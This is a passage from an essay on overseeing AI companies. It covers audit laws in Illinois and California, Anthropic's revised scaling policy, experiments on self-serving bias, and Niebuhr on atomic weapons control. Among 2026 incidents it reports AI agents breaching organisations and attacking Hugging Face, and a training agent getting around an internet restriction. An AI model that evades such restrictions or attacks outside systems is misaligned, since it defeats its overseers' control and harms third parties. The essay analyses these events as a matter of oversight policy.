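Illinois compares well in one respect. Developers must publish the audit report, so a careless auditor risks public embarrassment, which few auditors of textile plants had to fear. However, the developer may redact the report, and state officials receive the redacted copy. For security reasons, the developer may also forbid auditors to copy documents or take notes. These restrictions may be sensible, since the documents could help criminals or competitors, but they make it harder for anybody to check the auditor's work later.

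Even an incorruptible auditor could pass a company with a lax safety framework. The Act requires each developer to write its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous, and the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and that framework. If the middle form is right, the frameworks will tend to be lax where strictness would cost the company most. Researchers could check this by comparing the frameworks with rules that outsiders have written for the same risks.

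The penalties are small as well. A developer that fails to follow its own framework can be fined at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest companies the Act covers, with revenues of $500 million, these fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. In Gujarat, honest reports changed behaviour only at plants that stood to lose their electricity.

Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat reform with the arrangements it already has. The Act already requires large developers to share the cost of administering it through fees to a state agency. The agency could collect the auditors' fees in the same way, choose the auditors, and pay a second team to repeat a random part of their work. Assigning auditors at random every year would probably be impractical, because there are few developers and an auditor needs time to learn each one's systems. For financial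 audits, which have the same problem, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September, CIO Dive reported, one on organisations that assess whether AI systems comply with state law and the other on a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits covered by the second law without registering. The official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company while they are taking part in the audit.

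An auditor who hopes for a job can therefore be agreeable now and apply later, without either side mentioning it. A public choice economist would suspect that the industry influenced the change, though the drafts don't show who asked for it. The registry may still help, since the public can report misconduct and the state can remove an auditor. But it relies on someone noticing the misconduct, whereas the engineers in Gujarat did not wait for complaints.

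On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. If each company picks its own auditor, the accord recreates Gujarat's old system without a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. Trump also promised to name someone to oversee the accord. Because that person would answer to an elected president, voters could in principle act as Hurwicz's top-level guardians, but only if they found out that an audit had gone wrong.

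### Telling error from corruption

Several critics of these laws doubted that the auditors would be competent. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, state senator John Curran complains that nothing in the draft would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. Lawmakers then added competence requirements, but a representative of the industry group TechNet still objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". According to a California Legislature analysis, opponents of the 2025 version of California's registry bill argued that it came before standards and qualified auditors existed.

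These worries are about finitude, and they come partly from an industry that would rather not pay for audits, but they are reasonable. Two honest engineers who measure the same chimney will usually get similar results. Two honest reviewers might disagree about whether a company has done enough to prevent a cyberattack, so a different second opinion would be poor evidence that anyone lied. Pay for accuracy would also be hard to copy, since no one could say which reviewer was accurate. Repeat checks would work best on tests that produce a number, such as how often a model completes a dangerous task.

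Even such tests can go wrong without anyone cheating. In 2026 Meta blamed misconfigured tests on its contractor Irregular, an AI security company. A misconfigured test looks like error, since a contractor gains nothing from a mistake that its client has to explain in public. Hurry or a low fee could make such mistakes more common, and then the incentives would be partly responsible, as they were when plants paid auditors less than the cost of measuring. Meta's explanation may be true, but it deserves some caution, because a company that chooses and pays its tester also has an interest in blaming the tester.

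A long record of such mistakes would be more informative than any single one, but it could mislead. If a faulty test makes the client's model look dangerous, the client will probably complain, and the contractor will find and correct the mistake. The client has less reason to check a faulty test that makes the model look safe. The mistakes that survive would then favour the client even if everyone were honest and the contractor made its mistakes at random. Anyone who saw only the final record might take this pattern for corruption.

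The remedy is to check a random sample of tests, including those whose results nobody disputes. The Gujarat engineers did this, and it works against both kinds of fault. Neither the theologian nor the economist would object to it, and a statistician might well recommend it without relying on either.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. An embedded evaluator could see far more than an annual auditor, including results that never reach a published report. This would narrow the information gap between the overseer and the company, which is one half of the principal-agent problem.

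The other half, the overseer's own interests, depends on the terms of the arrangement. If the laboratory selects the evaluators and can end the arrangement, they have the same reason to be agreeable as an auditor who wants to keep a client, even if a foundation pays their salaries. The prospect of losing access can influence them in the same way, because access makes their work valuable. A fixed term that the laboratory cannot cut short would help, as would having an outside body appoint the evaluators.

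Even under good terms, evaluators who share an office with the people they assess will come to like some of them and see problems their way. Bazerman's argument about involvement applies much more to these evaluators than to an auditor who visits to measure dust. The doctrine of sin also adds most here, because evaluators who want to be fair may not notice that their judgement has shifted, and there will be no invented numbers to reveal it. Rotating the evaluators and having strangers repeat some of their assessments would be worthwhile even if nobody doubted their honesty. The people who run the laboratories are open to the same self-deception when they judge their own promises, as Anthropic did when it revised its pledge to pause.

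## Anthropic's pledge to pause and its later revision

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first AI company to publish rules for when it would stop training its own models. It withdrew the central promise in February 2026, before that promise had required it to stop training any model. Anthropic's own leaders decided what the promise required and whether to keep it, whereas Gujarat's plants at least had an outsider take the readings. Anthropic's leaders also published their reasons.

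### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) called the rules its Responsible Scaling Policy. They concerned catastrophes, which the company defined as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and placed its own models at the second level. A model would reach the third if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

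Each level required stronger safeguards. Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and also every three months. It pledged to stop training if a test gave a warning and the next level's safeguards were not ready. It could resume if it concluded that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one, but nobody outside the company had to agree. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

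In a footnote, Anthropic had already ruled out judging its models' danger relative to other companies' models, because it thought this could start a race to the bottom. A catastrophic risk from rivals' models would not make the same risk from Anthropic's models acceptable. The one exception was an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

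Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it was adopting the rules unilaterally and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect. As late as May 2025, the company described the policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What version 3.0 changed

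Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing safeguards whatever its rivals do. Stronger safeguards, including security that could withstand hackers working for a state, are now recommendations for the industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

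The GovAI researchers Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the exception for rivals had already widened once.

| Version | When Anthropic could go ahead without the safeguards it thought necessary | What it then had to do |
|---|---|---|
| First (2023) | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its case as far as possible |
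| Second (2024) | When a rival had passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards | Press the US government to regulate |
| Third (2026) | Whenever its leaders judge that the benefits justify the risks, with two exceptions | Explain the decision in a published report |

The exceptions concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay its own until it has a strong argument that the model is safe. It will also delay if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic cannot yet do the same. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition holds, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell.

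To make up for dropping the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must say when the company thinks its models pose a significant risk, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If the company relies heavily on the comparison with rivals to justify going ahead, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report.

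Outside reviewers are required to comment publicly on a report only if it covers one of the very capable models and leaves out important information. Anthropic chooses the reviewers. They must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and their success should not depend entirely on work from AI companies. By July, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy.

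### The company's reasons and the replies

Anthropic's main reason for the revision is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models," as Futurism reported.

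Anthropic (2026) also blames the state of testing. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue firmly that they are safe, but even a long laboratory trial did not clearly show that they are dangerous. That left the company with a weak argument to put to governments, which had in any case turned towards competitiveness and growth. One company may also be unable to build some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

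When Anthropic could not tell whether its models had reached the third level, it activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. Anthropic said the cost was reasonable. It therefore kept its promise while that was affordable and changed it before it became expensive, which either a prudent or a selfish company would do.

Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first and then warmed to it. They thought a pause was unlikely whatever the policy said, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that nobody will keep. But they regret losing the commitment to pause, because a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and could have moved others to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic finds the risk too high and defends the release anyway. If collective action really is the problem, they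 argue, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

Their most useful objection for testing the doctrine of sin is that Anthropic could have made more promises that were easy to keep, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing a model above a certain capability. Competition explains why a company would drop a burdensome promise, but it doesn't explain as well why the company would pass over easy ones. Anthropic did, however, take on other duties that required some effort and caused it some embarrassment.

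Some critics care less about the new rules than about the broken promise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as a matter of trust and notes that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, was not at Anthropic when the company made the commitments. In institutions, one group of people often makes a promise and another revises it, so the institution can break the promise without many individuals feeling that they have broken one.

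Williams and Freund also describe a less familiar reason for the change. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could have led to a very costly pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. This is close to what the middle form of universal corruption predicts, and the company's defenders offer it as an argument for the revision. The revision removed the penalty so that staff could assess the danger without fearing the answer.

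Anthropic could instead have kept the penalty and had someone else do the assessing, roughly as the Gujarat reform did. Risk Reports may well become more candid now that a bad one has no automatic consequence, but they may have little effect, like honest audits of plants that had little to fear from the regulator.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic withdrew its pledge, it and OpenAI stopped some of their work without waiting for rivals. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

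After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it recounts in *Path to Astra*. On 20 September an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a pause in all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported soon afterwards that the company had shelved the October release of its next model because of safety concerns.

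These decisions count against the view that competition makes it impossible for one company to pause alone. However, most of the pauses whose length is known lasted weeks, and they came after accidents that attracted journalists and investigators. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop before a model could do harm, without an accident to prompt it. A company that fears lawsuits and new laws has a selfish reason to pause after a public accident and much less reason to pause before one.

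OpenAI was slower to share bad news, and delayed telling Australia about a breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Competition explains the delay poorly, since promptly warning a government would not have given rivals a technical advantage. Fear of blame explains it better, and so might an honest wish to find out what had happened first. Staff can also persuade themselves each day that they do not yet know enough to report, so the delay does not show whether they were hiding the breach.

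### Olah at the Vatican

On 25 May 2026 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research into what happens inside AI models, spoke at the Vatican when Pope Leo XIV presented his encyclical on AI. *Address by Christopher Olah* (Olah, 2026) describes the pressures on every leading laboratory, including his own, to stay commercially viable and at the frontier of research, along with geopolitical pressure and "the older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition." Olah said these pressures will always influence the people in the laboratories, however sincere they are.

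A treaty that slowed every company and country equally would ease the commercial and geopolitical pressures, but it would do much less about pride and ambition. Someone who wants to be the person who made AI safe would still want that after rivals slowed down. Olah does not mention sin, and he counts pride among the incentives, as an economist with a broad definition might. But he also hopes for help from people who can see what those inside the laboratories cannot. A person can face a bad incentive and still see it clearly, so this hope brings him closer to the theologians' claim that self-interest also affects people's judgement.

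Olah's remedy is critics whom the incentives cannot influence, though a church may have incentives too. His candour is also limited as evidence, because he did not name any decision that pride had spoiled or mention the pledge his company had withdrawn three months earlier. A general confession is easy and makes the speaker look trustworthy, though Olah may have been sincere.

His chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar admission. Wagman (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" and reports his view that AI leaders, himself included, should not be the ones deciding the technology's future.

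### Race theory and group egoism

According to the theory of AI races, any rational company in Anthropic's position would have revised the pledge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% if every company races and 4% if they all pause. If Anthropic pauses alone and less careful companies set the pace, the risk is 11%. Even a company with no interest in money should then keep going as long as the others do, while arguing for a general pause, which is very nearly Anthropic's stated position.

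Suppose instead that a lone pause would reduce the risk to 9%, because there would be one fewer racer or because the pause would alarm governments into acting. The same unselfish company should then stop, though a selfish one would carry on in both cases. The argument depends on whether a lone pause would slightly lower or slightly raise the risk, which nobody can measure. The people best placed to estimate it work for a company that would lose a great deal by stopping. (Anthropic has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and filed confidential papers for a stock market listing.) Even an honest estimator with a bias of only two percentage points would put the risk at 11% when it was really 9%.

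Race theory also does not easily explain why Anthropic made the pledge in 2023. Anthropic had rivals then too, and its footnote shows that it had foreseen and rejected the argument about them. A fully rational company would either not have made the pledge or have made it while it required little of the company, knowing that it would not last.

Niebuhr offers a different explanation in *Moral Man and Immoral Society* (1932), where he argues that groups are more selfish than their members. An individual can sometimes see a dispute from the other side and give something up, but a group finds this much harder. Loyalty adds to the problem, because each member experiences working for the group as a sacrifice, and these sacrifices give the group more power to get what it wants. Niebuhr's main example was patriotism. An engineer who turns down an easier job to help a careful company win may be in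 the same position.

Niebuhr also thought that groups need to justify themselves. He observed that privileged classes defend their privileges as a fair return for their useful work for society, and he considered hypocrisy perhaps the most significant moral characteristic of nations. Anthropic makes this kind of argument when it claims that the public benefits when it stays at the frontier. The claim may also be true, just as a fire brigade that argues this way for a new engine sometimes does need one.

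The two explanations lead to similar advice, since both imply that a voluntary pledge will not hold under pressure unless an outside power enforces it. But if competition was the only problem, a company should comply willingly once the same rules bind its rivals, while if Niebuhr is right, it will keep finding reasons why the rules should not fully apply to it.

### Experiments on self-serving judgement

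Psychologists and economists have shown in experiments that people can sincerely misjudge a question in their own favour. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer (1995) gave 94 pairs of students the papers from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They tried to agree on a settlement, and delay cost them both money. If they failed, they had to accept a sum that a judge had already set but they had not been told.

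Before they bargained, each student privately guessed the judge's figure and earned a bonus for coming close. Exaggerating could not help them, because the other side never saw the guess. When students knew their role before reading the papers, those playing the motorcyclist guessed on average about $18,600 more than those playing the driver. The judge's actual figure was about $30,600. When students learned their role only after reading, the gap fell to about $6,900, and the share of pairs who failed to agree fell from 28% to 6%.

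In a follow-up that replicated the original result, 35% of the pairs who bargained in the ordinary way failed to agree, compared with 4% of the pairs who first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. Telling students about the bias did not make their guesses fairer, because they tended to assume that it affected the other side. These results suggest that preaching universal corruption is unlikely to improve people's judgement by itself, but that a specific exercise can.

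The students were playing for a few dollars, but professionals who speak for groups do something similar. Babcock, Loewenstein and Xianghong Wang (1996) asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which nearby districts were comparable to their own. The districts the unions listed paid teachers about $700 a year more than those the boards listed. Each side may have been preparing its bargaining position, so the survey separates sincere bias from tactics less cleanly than the students' private guesses do.

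The effect of timing in the first experiment is relevant to Anthropic. In 2023 the company was writing rules for models it had not built, so it was a little like the students who read the papers before learning their role. By 2026 its leaders knew what they would have to give up to follow the rules, which is a reason to trust the earlier judgement more. But they also knew much more about testing and politics by then, whereas the students read the same papers in both conditions.

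Anthropic now relies on disclosing a conflict of interest instead of a pause. Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) studied the effects of such disclosure. Participants guessed the value of coins in jars that they could see only briefly from a distance, with help from advisers who had seen the jars close up. On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they earned more if the participant guessed accurately, about $20 when they earned more if the participant guessed high, and about $24 when they also had to disclose that they earned more for high guesses.

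Recipients discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, so disclosure helped the advisers and not the people they advised. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerate because they expect their advice to be discounted, while others feel free to exaggerate once they have given fair warning. If fair warning has the same effect in companies, people who have published a candid account of a danger may feel more entitled to go ahead despite it.

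Later results are mixed. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found harmful effects of disclosure again in 2011, but Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters (2013) found that disclosing an adviser's interests neither hurt nor helped. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose a conflict mostly avoided having one and gave better advice. Anthropic cannot avoid having an interest in its own products, but it could let someone else decide whether they are safe enough.

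### Self-deception or strategy

If Anthropic's leaders privately expected in 2023 that they would drop the pledge once it became expensive, the pledge was a strategy. If their private forecasts matched their public ones, they were sincere and later changed their minds because of new evidence or their own interests. Internal messages and forecasts from 2023 and 2025 would be the best evidence. Outsiders could also ask researchers with and without shares in AI companies to estimate the effect of one company pausing alone, and pay them for accuracy where the answers can be checked. A gap between the groups would suggest self-serving bias, although people who doubt that AI is dangerous may also be more willing to take shares.

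How the company treats outside judges is also informative. Someone who is deceiving himself expects a fair judge to agree with him, so he has no reason to avoid one, while a strategist would prefer a judge he can influence. Anthropic's promise to accept embedded evaluators fits sincerity a little better, but a strategist who picks the evaluators could make the same promise.

The direction of the revisions is weaker evidence. Honest learning should sometimes make rules stricter, and version 3.0 did add a category for sabotage by AI systems and extend the reports to some models the company uses only internally. But each change to the exception for rivals made it wider. In 2024 Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six, saying that frequent tests were crowding out thorough ones. The company gave a reasonable explanation for each change, but it would probably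 have done so whether it was learning or rationalizing.

The public evidence does not settle the question, and there may be no single answer for a whole company. A few of Anthropic's leaders could have seen the pledge as temporary while hundreds of employees believed in it, and some people may have moved from one view to the other without noticing.

Anthropic's rules would require it to match its rivals or delay if all of them could make strong safety arguments for their most capable models. That situation would test race theory, which predicts that Anthropic would comply willingly because pausing would no longer give the lead to a careless rival. If Anthropic instead decided that its rivals' arguments were too weak to count, outsiders would need to check whether it judged its own by the same standard.

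## Reinhold Niebuhr on the control of atomic weapons

In 1945 governments faced a problem much like Anthropic's. The United States had the atomic bomb, other countries could build one, and nobody had the power to make them all stop. Reinhold Niebuhr wrote about it ten weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. His Christian realism is the best-known political theory built on the doctrine of sin, and we can compare his published forecasts with eighty years of events.

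### From anxiety to the balance of power

In *The Nature and Destiny of Man*, Niebuhr argues that anxiety leads people to deny their human limits, and he calls this denial pride. Someone who wants to be completely safe can never have enough power, so the wish to live turns into a wish to dominate. Law & Liberty's *Reinhold Niebuhr, Christian Democratic Realist* explains that Niebuhr thought self-interest distorts reasoning too, so reason cannot be relied on to stop the turn toward domination.

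Within a country, a government can restrain everyone, but the people who run it are also sinners. In *The Children of Light and the Children of Darkness* (1944), Niebuhr therefore defended democracy because people are unjust as well as capable of justice. His "children of darkness" recognise no law above their own interests. The "children of light" recognise a higher law but underestimate the power of self-interest in others and in themselves. Like Madison, he wanted checks on every power, and he thought idealists needed them as much as cynics did.

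No government stands above countries, and Niebuhr thought that groups were more selfish than their members. Chivvis (2021) describes the resulting spiral in *The Humility of Restraint*. One state's power makes other states insecure and therefore afraid, and fear strengthens the desire for power that they already had. Niebuhr concluded that only force could hold force in check. He therefore relied on balances of power, which he thought unstable, because he saw nothing better.

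This argument involves two motives that are easy to confuse. A state might arm because it fears its neighbours or because it is proud, and only pride needs a doctrine of sin to explain it.

### The forecasts of October 1945

In *The Atomic Issue*, Niebuhr (1945) first attacked the American belief that the bomb was a secret. Most of the science had been public for decades, and he thought that good scientists and technicians in any country could work out the rest in eighteen months to three years. He then considered three policies.

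The first was to outlaw the bomb. Niebuhr objected that governments had successfully outlawed only poison gas, and only because it had little military use. A ban on the bomb would also need inspectors in every physics laboratory, every mine and almost every type of factory, and a report of cheating might start the war the ban was meant to prevent. Countries without the bomb would never think the ban fair, since the countries that had built one would still know how to do it. And a ban could at best keep the bomb from being used at the start of a major war, because nothing would stop the two sides from using it before the end.

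The second policy was a world government that would outlaw war itself. Niebuhr thought it would be easier to set an authority over ten roughly equal powers than over two dominant powers that distrusted each other.

The third policy was to offer to share the secret, perhaps through international laboratories, while reopening every dispute between the Soviet Union and the West. Niebuhr preferred this policy but admitted that no American government would dare to try it. He remarked that people respond more to immediate resentments, even small ones, than to ultimate dangers, however great.

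Niebuhr published the essay in a Christian magazine but did not use the word "sin" in it. He argued from the state of physics, the record of earlier bans and the positions of the two great powers.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards. Its advisers, led by David Lilienthal, shared Niebuhr's doubts about inspection. To reduce the need for it, they proposed that an international authority own or manage the uranium mines and the plants that could make material for bombs. Inspectors would then not have to guess a country's intentions, because a country that ran such a plant itself would be breaking the rules.

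The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations in June. He added that violators should face certain punishment, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy the bombs and then discuss controls. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement, the plan went no further.

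Niebuhr's forecast that no ban would look fair to both sides closely fits this failure. The Americans thought they were offering to give up a unique advantage. The Soviets saw a plan under which the Americans would keep their bombs while foreigners surveyed Soviet territory, and a UN full of American allies would judge any violation. Each side may have been sincere, like the students who read the same lawsuit and disagreed about a fair settlement. But fear alone could have produced the same result. Stalin was already building a bomb and might have refused any terms.

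### The case against world government

The atomic bomb convinced some people that only a world government could save civilisation. Niebuhr answered them in April 1949 in "The Illusion of World Government", part of which appears in Foreign Affairs' *What Was the Liberal Order?* (2017). He argued that modern technology had made countries depend on one another without making them trust one another. He thought advocates of world government assumed it must be possible because it was desirable. He also thought they imagined that individuals had once created communities by writing down laws and appointing someone to enforce them.

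Niebuhr argued that people respected one another's rights in particular communities long before anyone wrote a legal code, and that police can enforce a law only if nearly everybody obeys it anyway, leaving just a stubborn minority to deal with. He concluded that only a tyrant can create a government simply by decree, and that a government can do only a little to unite a divided community. He still wanted to strengthen whatever ties existed, and he defended the United Nations against critics who found it too weak.

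Very little of this depends on the doctrine of sin. A historian with an optimistic view of human nature could agree that trust has to come before enforcement. Other objections to world government don't depend on the doctrine either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes the fear that a world government would become a tyranny, which it traces to Kant among others, and the fear that it would erase distinct cultures. The idea has returned despite these objections, which *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) links to dangers that no single state causes or can remove.

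### How the forecasts turned out

| Niebuhr's expectation in 1945 | What happened | What he based it on |
|---|---|---|
| Other countries could build a bomb within three years | The Soviet Union tested one after nearly four | Physics and engineering |
| No effective ban for decades | No country with the bomb has joined a general ban | The record of earlier bans |
| Inspection would increase mistrust | Sometimes, but it often reassured | Existing mistrust |
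| Countries without the bomb would think any system unfair | Many have, and some refused to join | Unequal positions |
| No world government soon | None | Two rival powers, each too strong to govern |

Niebuhr's record here is good. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, thought the Soviets might need twenty years. *The Aftermath of War* dates the news of their first explosion to autumn 1949, a few months after Niebuhr's essay on world government came out. But Niebuhr was right because he listened to the scientists.

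Niebuhr was most clearly wrong about inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, helps countries use peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert it to weapons. Nearly every country without the bomb agreed to such checks under a 1968 treaty. Because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, inspectors can track these materials instead of visiting every laboratory and factory. They audit records, take measurements, and leave seals and cameras behind. Somebody else can measure the materials again, as with the dust in Gujarat's chimneys.

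In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. Inspection only partly explains the lower number, since American promises of protection and the cost of a bomb also discouraged countries from building one.

The inspectors have had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, and the inspectors learned its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The agency then drew up rules that give inspectors wider access in countries that accept them. In 1992 its measurements contradicted North Korea's account of its plutonium, but nobody could make North Korea resolve the discrepancy, and it tested a bomb in 2006. In early 2003 the inspectors reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded anyway, and later searches showed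 that the inspectors had been right.

In these last two cases the checkers did their work well, but governments ignored it or failed to act on it. This counts against the claim that corruption spoils every overseer, but it fits Niebuhr's view that institutions can do little against a powerful or determined state. Rivals have also accepted inspection, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of missiles and inspect each other's sites. Niebuhr could have replied that they did so only after relations had begun to improve, which was the condition he set in 1945.

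Niebuhr's forecast about fairness has proved more accurate. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep their weapons and exempts them from the inspections it requires of other members. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Niebuhr's record outside atomic policy is more mixed. Chivvis credits him with predicting in 1932 that the League of Nations could not prevent war. A year later, Niebuhr wrote an article on the assumption that capitalism was dying. He based both forecasts on much the same view of human nature, so that view cannot explain why the first was right.

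### Waltz's objection

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known objection to explaining war by human nature. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), he calls this kind of explanation the "first image" and discusses Niebuhr as one of its pessimists, along with Augustine, Spinoza and Hans Morgenthau, who traced conflict to a lust for power.

Waltz argues that we look for causes to account for differences. If people were always at war, or always at peace, nobody would ask why. Human nature may have caused the war of 1914, he writes, but then it also caused the peace of 1910. Many things changed in those four years, but human nature did not. He compares the explanation to a runner saying he lost a race because he ran too slowly. The answer is correct, but it would help more to know how he had trained or slept.

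The evidence is also too flexible to settle whether people are good or bad. Anyone can point to murders and thefts to show that people are bad, or to charity and self-sacrifice to show that they are good. The amount of crime might prove that people are wicked, or we might marvel that there is so little of it in such hard circumstances. Waltz thinks that writers' moods determine whether they accept the claim that things happen because people are bad.

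The premise also does not settle what to do. Augustine and Niebuhr held nearly the same view of human nature, but Augustine feared anarchy so much that he would accept tyranny, while Niebuhr wanted checks on rulers. Waltz finds many of Niebuhr's specific judgements arbitrary and says they could as easily be reversed.

The political scientist John Herz offered another explanation for the struggle for power, which he called the security dilemma. Where nobody can protect a state from its neighbours, it has to arm itself, and its weapons frighten them into arming too, even if none of these states is wicked. Waltz himself favoured this kind of explanation, which attributes the struggle to the absence of any authority above states.

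Waltz's own explanation has a similar weakness, since no authority stood above states in 1910 either. He allowed for this by saying that the absence of such an authority permits wars, while particular disputes start them. A theologian could say the same of sin. Rolf (2025), in *What’s wrong with these pictures?*, points out that Waltz later reversed his reason for dismissing the human factor. In 1959 he dismissed it because it was constant and could not explain variation, but in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) he dismissed it because it varied and could not explain why war keeps recurring. If the question is why war recurs, a constant such as sin is a plausible explanation.

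### Why no settlement is final

Waltz gives the best reply to his own objection. Human nature may not explain why one year brings war and another peace, he writes, but it can explain the "necessary imperfections" of every political arrangement. Niebuhr derives one maxim, "do not expect too much", from his primary cause, sin. He gets everything else, including which arrangements are better and what to change, from secondary causes such as the way states organise and balance power. Niebuhr seems to have partly agreed. In a passage Waltz quotes, he says that the particular plight of modern civilisation was in a sense not due to human sinfulness, because politics has to take collective greed for granted.

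The doctrine of sin implies that any agreement to control atomic weapons has some risk of collapse, because somebody will always be tempted to break it, but it doesn't help estimate that risk. If the risk is 1% a year, the agreement has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99^100) and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. If the risk is 0.1% a year, its chance of lasting a century is about 90%. That difference matters a great deal to a government negotiating a treaty.

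An agreement can last indefinitely even if its risk of collapse never reaches zero. If the chance of collapse is 10% in the first decade and halves in each later one, the chance that the agreement never collapses is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%. An agreement is certain to collapse eventually only if the risk does not shrink fast enough.

Niebuhr held that each advance in knowledge and technique brings new possibilities of evil along with the good, and the atomic bomb was a clear example. He therefore had reason to think the danger would not keep shrinking, since new dangers would arise as fast as institutions learned to handle the old ones. His view of technical progress is a claim about technology and history, which people can study, and the argument depends on it more than on the doctrine of sin.

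### A doctrine that fits every outcome

*Democracy and Sin* (Hartman, 2015) quotes Niebuhr's remark that original sin is the only empirically verifiable doctrine of the Christian faith, a line Niebuhr credited to The Times Literary Supplement. The remark is a very good joke against optimists, but it is weak as a claim about evidence. As the philosopher Karl Popper argued, confirmations are easy to find for almost any theory, and a theory is informative only if it rules out some outcome that might occur.

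The four-year American monopoly on the bomb shows that Niebuhr's account of pride can fit opposite policies. If the United States had used it to force the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe, Niebuhr's readers would have recognised the pride of the powerful. Instead the United States offered to give up the bomb, on terms that kept its advantage for the time being, and they can recognise pride in that as well. In another passage Waltz quotes, Niebuhr wrote that human nature is so complex that it "justifies almost every assumption and prejudice".

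Some secular philosophers were harsher. According to Modern Age, Morton White regarded Niebuhr's thought as religious obscurantism, and Sidney Hook had complained earlier of a new failure of nerve. That seems unfair to the 1945 essay, which made claims that events could have refuted. If Stalin had accepted the Baruch Plan, or if inspectors had moved freely through both countries in 1950, Niebuhr would have been wrong. The middle form of universal corruption also rules out power that goes unchecked for a long time and stays fair. But someone has to define "fair" beforehand, or any result could be made to fit the claim.

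### Followers on both sides

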